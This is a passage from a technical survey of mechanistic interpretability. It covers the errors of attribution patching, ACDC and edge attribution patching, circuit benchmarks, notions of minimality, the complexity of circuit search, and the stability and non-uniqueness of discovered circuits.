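The smoothness assumption can also fail. Let M be the ReLU function, with a = 0.5 and d = −2. The true effect is −0.5 and the estimate is −2. The second derivative is zero at the start, middle and end of the path, so the reliability score, the estimated L<sub>3</sub> and the estimated error bound are all 0, although the actual error is 1.5. No finite L<sub>3</sub> exists here, because the slope jumps from 1 to 0 at the kink. Smaller steps still help, since only the step that crosses the kink introduces an error, but the worst-case error shrinks as 1/K instead of 1/K².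 With five steps, the estimate is −0.8.

The models in these experiments mostly use smooth variants of ReLU, for which the assumption is reasonable. But many sparse autoencoders use ReLU itself, and Zhang and Wang leave the extra error this causes to future work.

### Earlier warnings and repairs

Researchers knew that the approximation was poor well before they had a theory of its error. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects for the edges of a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates averaged about twice the true effects. When they gradually moved one badly estimated edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric followed a tanh-like curve that flattened out.

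Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered circuits that people had already found by hand, and did so better than the slower search method ACDC on two of three tasks. Ranking edges roughly requires much less accuracy than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues also pointed out that the method fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence from the original model's output. This divergence is zero before any patch and never negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient, and therefore every estimate, is zero.

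Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for important components that attribution patching misses, and traced the misses to two causes. One is saturation. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is almost flat when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose a weight is 0.9997 and a patch lowers the underlying score by 10, which drops the weight to 0.12. The true change is −0.88, but the gradient predicts −0.003. (The reliability score would be about 5 here, a clear warning, though the one-step correction would only reach −0.02.)

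The other cause is cancellation. If a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero.

The AtP\* method recomputes the softmax exactly for patches that affect attention weights, and uses the linear approximation only for the steps after it. To counter cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's contribution to the gradient switched off, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Both changes reduced the number of false negatives in tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

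AtP\* remains a heuristic, and Kramár and colleagues say that it might still miss some effects. They supplement it with a check that patches random subsets of components and compares the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect that AtP\* missed. The limit is a statistical guarantee that depends on the effects of separate patches roughly adding up and on a test that assumes roughly normal data.

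### Learning the error from exact measurements

Researchers can also use a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt many estimates are wrong in the same direction. Their method patches a small random sample of components, takes the median error and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

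With 256 measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error on three tasks by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each head's typical error from some prompts and applying it to others. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% relative to uncorrected estimates, but on IOI with Qwen2.5-7B the error rose by 52%. They had measured errors mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and those errors did not predict the errors on other prompts well.

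This approach does not use L<sub>3</sub>. Its guarantee comes from random sampling and concerns how well the sample's median represents all the errors on that prompt. For a sample of 64, the theorem guarantees with at least 95% probability that the median lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the errors. Whether the shift helps depends on how similar the errors are.

A random sample gives an upper bound on how common large errors are. If none of 64 sampled errors exceeds some threshold, then with 95% confidence, at most about 4.6% of the layer's neurons have errors above it. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that still allows about 650 with large errors, possibly including the ones an auditor cares about.

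### What exact patching leaves open

With unlimited compute nobody would need any of these estimates. The remaining problems concern the target itself.

Patching can only detect what differs between the two inputs. A head that detects questions about capitals may have the same activation on the French and Italian sentences. Then d = 0 and patching the head has exactly zero effect, even if the model could not answer without that head. Nanda makes the same point about IOI, where swapping the names does not show how the model determines that it should produce a name.

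The method of corrupting the input also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the model's representation of it. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak from word swaps. An influential earlier claim about where models store facts relied on noise. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with probability as the metric, word swaps identified one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, while noise identified none of them. Noise did find a repeated-name head that word swaps missed.

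Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise, because noise may push the network into states it never reaches on real text. Word swaps reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a patched run still combines activations from two inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that a patch to part of an activation can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers dispute how often this happens.

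Backup components make important parts look less important than they are. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. Removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. The 0.2 correctly measures the effect of removal, but it understates the head's direct contribution by more than half.

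The backups are also easy to miss. GPT-2 small has eight documented backup heads for IOI, which become important when the main name-copying heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, and a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%. "Backup" may not be the right description, however. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair in IOI reflects an opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model, so that nothing new switches on when a head is removed.

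Finally, effects measured one at a time need not add up to the joint effect. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one alone has no effect, but corrupting both destroys the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves a general formula in which the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus interaction terms for the components and their combinations. Zhang and Wang's bounds cover each patch on its own, so they leave out the interactions between components.

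Interactions are sometimes small. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) found that the effects of two connected IOI heads nearly add up when the researcher fixes both outputs. This differs from adding the results of two ordinary patches, because patching the earlier head alone lets the later one recompute its output. Finding out how the pair behaved took interventions beyond single patches. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible sets of heads, so anyone looking for a circuit has to choose which combinations to test.

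## ACDC and the search for small circuits

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) avoids most of these combinations by testing one edge at a time and never revisiting a decision. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed it to automate the long series of patching experiments in circuit research (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). Researchers still choose the behaviour, the metric and how finely to divide the model before these experiments begin.

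### How ACDC works

The user first describes the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the output, and the model's attention heads and MLPs. An edge from u to v represents the output of u as one term in the input of v. Because the residual stream sums the outputs of earlier components, each component connects to components in all later layers, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges.

The user also supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

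1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Start with the whole graph as the candidate circuit H. Visit the output node first and work back towards the input.
3. At each node, try the incoming edges one by one, starting with those from the latest layers.
4. To test the edge from u to v, give v the stored output of u from the corrupted prompt. Other components still receive the current output of u, and every edge removed earlier stays patched.
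5. Measure how far the predictions are now from those of the full model G.
6. If the distance has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The distance is the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts. For a full model that gives token t the probability P(t) and a circuit that gives it Q(t), this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

If the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. ACDC removes an edge e when

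D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

This rule limits the increase in divergence from each removal but sets no separate limit on the total. With τ = 0.01 and 30,000 removed edges, it guarantees only that the final divergence is below 300, which is too loose to be useful. Users therefore need to measure the final divergence.

ACDC's result also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. ACDC can cut off the first one it tests without losing the right answer, but then has to keep the other. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the head it cut off.

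### What it recovered in 2023

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. On this task and indirect object identification (IOI), ACDC matched the circuits found by hand better than two older pruning methods did.

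ACDC was also sensitive to its settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it patched in activations from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it patched in zeros. It tended to miss attention heads that make the right answer less likely. On the IOI task, it never found these heads using logit difference as its metric, and found them using KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

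Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits were an imperfect standard, because they probably included some unnecessary edges and left out some important ones. Agreement with these circuits shows that ACDC can reproduce what careful researchers found, including any mistakes they made.

### Edge attribution patching and the benchmarks

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues compared with ACDC, uses attribution patching to score all the edges at once. It scores the edge from u to v by multiplying the change at u's output by the gradient at v's input, then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Because EAP scores every edge with the rest of the model intact, it can give the edges of two interchangeable heads scores near zero and drop both heads, whereas ACDC would keep one.

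Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods on the Python documentation task. They ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept and recovered the known circuit better than with EAP alone.

EAP-IG, a later version of EAP, reduces the error in EAP's scores by averaging the gradient over several points (usually five) between the clean and corrupted prompts, as Integrated Gradients does.

Search methods can be compared on models built to have known circuits. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers so that swapping activations inside a chosen circuit has the same effect as in a known program, and swapping activations elsewhere has no effect. On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Plain EAP probably did badly because the gradients in these models were very small. Even in these models,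 the "true" circuit depends on the type of patch. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, components outside the circuit also affected the output.

For ordinary language models, the main benchmark is the one that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If the full model scores 4, the fully patched model −4 and the circuit 3, then f = 7/8. The benchmark computes f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and takes the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1. A score of 0 is best.

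| Model and task | Random edges | Exact patching of each edge | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI | 0.74 | not run | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1, hard science questions | 0.74 | not run | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The EAP-IG column shows results for the version that interpolates between input embeddings, which performed best on average across the benchmark. ACDC has no entry, so the benchmark does not show how it compares on these models.

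Exact patching measures each edge's effect without error, but this does not guarantee a good circuit. On Qwen-2.5, it produced much worse circuits than either approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

These scores barely reflect how well a method does on small circuits. The area gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the area. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing at those sizes would lose only about 0.01. ACDC's greater-than circuit, with 0.2% of the edges, falls in this range.

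*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. The most successful entries averaged the scores of several methods or discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. The second approach also replaced greedy selection with integer programming. It matched or beat EAP-IG on most tasks but did much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.45 to EAP-IG's 0.14 (lower is better).

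### What a returned circuit is guaranteed to be

The divergence between an ACDC circuit and the full model is an exact measurement, but it applies only to the prompts and patching scheme the researcher used.

Testing the finished circuit on new, randomly drawn prompts can add a statistical guarantee, but only for the patching scheme used in the test. The prompts used in the search can't be reused for this test, because ACDC selected the edges to fit them.

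People also want a circuit to be small, since extra components make it harder to understand and may be irrelevant to the behaviour. Whether ACDC finds a small circuit depends on how "small" is defined.

### Four notions of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. All four must pass a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence is below a limit.

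- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if any single component is removed.
- A subset-minimal circuit fails if any group of one or more components is removed.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit.

Their example is a model with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes compute

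- v<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>
- v<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>
- v<sub>4</sub> = v<sub>5</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> ⊕ x<sub>2</sub>
- v<sub>6</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> ⊕ x<sub>2</sub> = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The model's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Two equal terms cancel, so v<sub>2</sub> cancels v<sub>3</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> cancels v<sub>5</sub>, and the output is x<sub>2</sub>. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes is x<sub>2</sub> for every input.

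| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | yes | no | no | no |
| v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>3</sub> | yes | yes | no | no |
| v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> | yes | yes | yes | no |
| v<sub>1</sub> | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full model is quasi-minimal because removing v<sub>1</sub> changes the output, but it isn't locally minimal because v<sub>6</sub> can be removed without changing the output. In the second circuit, removing v<sub>2</sub> alone gives x<sub>2</sub> ⊕ x<sub>1</sub>, which is wrong, and removing either of the other nodes alone also gives a wrong output. But removing v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> together leaves only v<sub>1</sub>, which gives the right output. In the third circuit, the two nodes together compute x<sub>1</sub> ⊕ (x<sub>1</sub> ⊕ x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>2</sub>. Neither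 node gives this output alone, but v<sub>1</sub> does.

The last two circuits share no nodes. A researcher could prove that v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>4</sub> form a subset-minimal circuit and still be wrong to conclude that the model depends on them.

### When greedy search is enough

A greedy search starts with the whole model, tries to remove each component once, and keeps a removal if the remaining circuit is still faithful. On the XOR model, it can remove only v<sub>6</sub>, whatever order it uses, so it returns a locally minimal circuit of five nodes even though one node would be enough.

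In other models, a single pass may not even reach local minimality. Suppose two components add 0.4 and −0.6 to the logit difference, and a circuit is faithful if its logit difference is within 0.5 of the full model's. The search tests the −0.6 component first and keeps it, because removing it would cause an error of 0.6. It then removes the 0.4 component. Removing the −0.6 component would now reduce the error from 0.4 to 0.2, but a single pass doesn't test that component again.

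According to Hadad and colleagues, a single pass needs one faithfulness test per component. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed always produces a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components, which is up to about a billion tests for 32,000 edges.

One greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotone, since v<sub>1</sub> is faithful alone but not together with v<sub>2</sub>.

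To see why, suppose the search returns C, but C would still be faithful without some group of components S. Pick any component i in S. When the search tested i, the circuit contained at least all of C, so removing i still left every component of C outside S. Those components form a faithful circuit by assumption, so by monotonicity the circuit without i was faithful too. The search would therefore have removed i, which contradicts i being in C.

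Real models have components that oppose each other, such as the heads in IOI that work against the right answer, so there is no reason to expect an ordinary test on sampled prompts to be monotone. ACDC also departs from the theorem by limiting the increase in divergence at each step rather than applying a fixed test to each circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that one demanding kind of test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes cannot make it fail. The test requires the circuit to match the model over a whole region of inputs, whatever values the other components take within an allowed range. A circuit that matches the model for every allowed value of a component also matches it for the value that component has when it joins the circuit. The proof requires the allowed range to include combinations of activations from different inputs.

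With a monotone test, it is also possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. Suppose a model needs component A and at least one of B and C. Removing A breaks the model, as does removing both B and C. Hadad and colleagues call {A} and {B, C} blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, so here it needs at least two components. Finding more blocking sets can raise this lower limit. In some of their experiments on small image classifiers, the greedy circuit matched the limit in size, which proved that it was cardinally minimal.

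### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of such searches grows with network size. They analysed multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.

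| Problem | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons to patch so that the output becomes that of another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to k neurons from a set H never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
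| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |

The first four problems are hard in the same worst-case sense as finding a short sufficient reason, even when the network is shallow. The hard searches are also difficult to approximate. No efficient algorithm always finds a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or gets as close to that size as the user wants in exchange for more computing time. Using randomness or allowing a few wrong answers doesn't remove these limits.

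Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is easy with binary search. The search puts the neurons in any order and considers circuits made of the first n of them. The full network gives the right output and, unless the task is trivial, the empty circuit does not. Testing the halfway point shows which half contains a switch from wrong to right, and repeating this leaves two circuits that differ by a single neuron. The larger circuit is faithful, and the extra neuron is a breaking point. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

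Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why its circuits often look sensible but turn out to contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### What hardness implies for trained models

These are worst-case results, like the impossibility theorem for input attribution, so they don't show that any particular trained model is a hard case. They also describe how computing time grows with size, so they set no limit for a model of fixed size. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems with specialised software, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting the NP-complete circuit problems into a form that such software can handle.

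Knowing a model's structure can also help. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found this for the related problem of removing a model's inputs. Checking a single removal is coNP-complete in general but can be tractable if the model is a decision tree.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say that the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often return unfaithful or bloated circuits. This is weak evidence, because the fault may lie only in the methods. Greedy search also returns a bloated circuit on the XOR model, where the smallest circuit is easy to find by checking all 64 subsets.

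Given these results, anyone who claims to have found the smallest circuit in a large model needs an argument specific to that model, such as a matching lower bound on circuit size from blocking sets, because no general-purpose algorithm can be relied on to supply one. A claim that a circuit is sufficient on certain prompts can be checked by running the circuit on them.

Auditors can also make a hard problem manageable by narrowing it. For example, they can check whether removing some combination of neurons from a set H changes the output. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of H, but not with the size of the network. For 20 suspect neurons and one input, an auditor could test every combination in about a million runs.

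## How stable and how unique a discovered circuit is

Even if a circuit is sufficient on the prompts a researcher tried, other prompts might have led to a different circuit, or a very different circuit might have passed the same test.

### Circuits as estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of patching edge e on one pair of inputs, where x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Researchers usually want the average effect over a whole distribution of such pairs:

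μ<sub>e</sub> = E[S(e, x, x′)]

They have only a finite sample of pairs, so they estimate μ<sub>e</sub> by the sample average. A selection rule then turns the averages into a graph, for example by keeping every edge whose average is above a cutoff.

The selection step can turn small estimation errors into large differences between circuits. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10, an edge has a true average effect of 0.11, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The edge then falls below the cutoff in about 31% of samples. A circuit with many such edges will vary from sample to sample.

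Méloux and colleagues measured how much edge effects vary across inputs by exactly patching every edge of GPT-2 small on the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, and for EAP's gradient-based estimates it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent pairs gives a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is good enough for an edge with a large effect but not for one near the cutoff.

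More data does not help if an edge's average effect is the wrong thing to estimate. An edge with an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has an average effect of 0.5, which is wrong for both halves. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with different syntax. The circuit found on one variant often failed on the other, and in some pairs both circuits failed on each other's prompts.

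### What resampling shows

The bootstrap is a standard way to measure sampling error. It draws a new dataset from the original one with replacement, so some prompts repeat and about 37% are left out. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such datasets and repeated the whole discovery process on each, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their third task was subject–verb agreement.

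They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56. The mean index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 when they generated new datasets for the same task, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

The bootstrap average hides large differences. In the table, circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

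| Task and model | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum mean index of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable. Only one row reaches it, but several rows describe circuits that should be rejected anyway because they disagree with the model on most inputs. The greater-than rows are more worrying, because those circuits are fairly accurate and still share few edges with each other.

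The 0.561 figure may also overstate how much circuits would differ between researchers who each collected their own prompts. For Llama on IOI, using newly generated datasets raised the index from 0.39 to 0.86 and cut the error from 0.66 to 0.15. Sampling noise alone should affect new datasets about as much as resampled ones, so something about the original dataset or the repeated prompts probably made the resampled results worse.

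Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. On the greater-than task with Llama Instruct, one version of EAP returned 28 edges and another returned 10. The two circuits shared only three edges but had nearly equal errors, 0.19 and 0.20. On IOI, a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit had only one edge in common.

Still, the methods leave out mostly the same edges. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared.

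Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they extracted circuits only with EAP and its variants, measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, and used only three simple tasks. They also note that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core of edges when only the unimportant ones vary.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a core. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

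They also compared ACDC with EAP-IG at equal circuit sizes. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15%. Some of the instability in the table may therefore come from gradient-based scoring.

### Rival explanations

An unstable method gives different answers on different samples, and more data may fix this. Non-identifiability means that several explanations satisfy the chosen criteria equally well, even with unlimited data. In the six-node XOR model, v<sub>1</sub> alone and the pair v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> both give the right output on every input, so no dataset can give a reason to prefer one over the other. A search that always tests the nodes in the same order will still return the same circuit every time. Stable results therefore do not prove that a circuit is unique, and Méloux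 and colleagues point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for non-identifiability directly, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

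A single neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron computes a + b for inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1. Its activations are all consistent with OR if the cutoff is 0.5, and with AND if the cutoff is 1.5.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one. Selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

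These are toy networks, and the authors accept that large language models might behave differently. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for rival circuits, meaning different subgraphs that can each perform the same task with every other edge set to zero. They penalized each new search for reusing edges from earlier results. For IOI, they found two subgraphs, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as random subgraphs of those sizes would share. Only 11 edges appeared in the results of all 20 searches.

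ACDC also returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, keeping the threshold fixed. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges were in all of them.

The number of rival circuits depends on how strictly the researcher defines the behaviour. Requiring only that a circuit score the right name above the wrong one is a lenient test. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the search scored circuits only on the right answer, and 0.34 when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution.

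Chen and colleagues also prove that such rivals exist, assuming that edges contribute roughly additively to the output. Part of the reason is the number of possible subsets. For example, 20 edges that each contribute between 0 and 1 form 1,048,576 subsets. Their totals all lie between 0 and 20, so at least two must be within 0.00002 of each other. If the model's answer outscores the alternatives by more than that, swapping one subset for the other cannot change the answer. The full theorem also shows that the rivals can have little overlap. The guarantee is conditional because real networks are only approximately additive.

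### Whether rivals matter

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025) describe this pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Chen and colleagues similarly regard each circuit they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but as one of many realisations of the behaviour.

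This position is reasonable for circuits that agree on every experiment, as the two formulations of mechanics do, but two circuits may agree only on the test that selected them. In the XOR model, v<sub>1</sub> alone and the circuit of v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>4</sub> are both perfectly faithful, yet each leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention on the full model. Removing v<sub>2</sub> changes the output to x<sub>2</sub> ⊕ x<sub>1</sub>, which is wrong whenever x<sub>1</sub> is 1, but someone who takes v<sub>1</sub> to be the whole mechanism would expect no effect. Someone who believes in the circuit of v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>4</sub> would make the same mistake about removing v<sub>1</sub>.

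Finding another circuit that produces the same behaviour does not refute the claim that the first circuit's components are sufficient for it, but it does refute the claim that the model can produce the behaviour only through those components. An auditor who plans to monitor a circuit for signs of a dangerous behaviour needs the claim of exclusivity to hold, not just the claim of sufficiency.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

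Statistical tests can check some properties of a circuit without searching for rivals. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests, each with a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. With the tolerance they used, the circuit must score higher on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
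- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge usually would. For comparison, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from those, on the assumption that they are irrelevant.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

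| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If its assumptions hold, the test fails an ideal circuit at most 5% of the time, so a failure is a statistical guarantee that something is wrong. A pass means only that the data did not reveal a problem, and almost any circuit would pass on a small enough dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real defects. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores 5 points too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the rest would pass.

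The failures can be informative. Removing about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, has little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also offer a more lenient test, whose null hypothesis is that the circuit fails to beat a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. Here a circuit passes when the null hypothesis is rejected, so passing is positive evidence. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail all three strict tests.

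### A certificate of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go beyond measuring stability and prove a form of it. They use randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers developed to make classifiers provably robust to small changes in their inputs. Here the input is the dataset of prompts or images, and the procedure can wrap any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example independently with probability p.
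2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Certify a component as "in" if the counts show, with high confidence, that its probability of entering exceeds a threshold τ. Certify it as "out" if its probability of staying out exceeds τ. Otherwise abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

The certificate covers any combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions of examples, where r is the largest whole number satisfying

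r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

Suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability p<sup>r</sup>, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the algorithm receives the same data as it would have without the replacements. The replacements can therefore lower a component's probability of entering by at most 1 − p<sup>r</sup>. If that probability was above τ before the replacements, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p<sup>r</sup>) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the radius is 9. After nine replacements the probability is still above 0.53, but a tenth could take it below one half.

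The only randomness comes from the deletions, so the guarantee requires no assumption about how the examples were collected. Anani and colleagues set the confidence at 99.9% and correct for testing many components at once.

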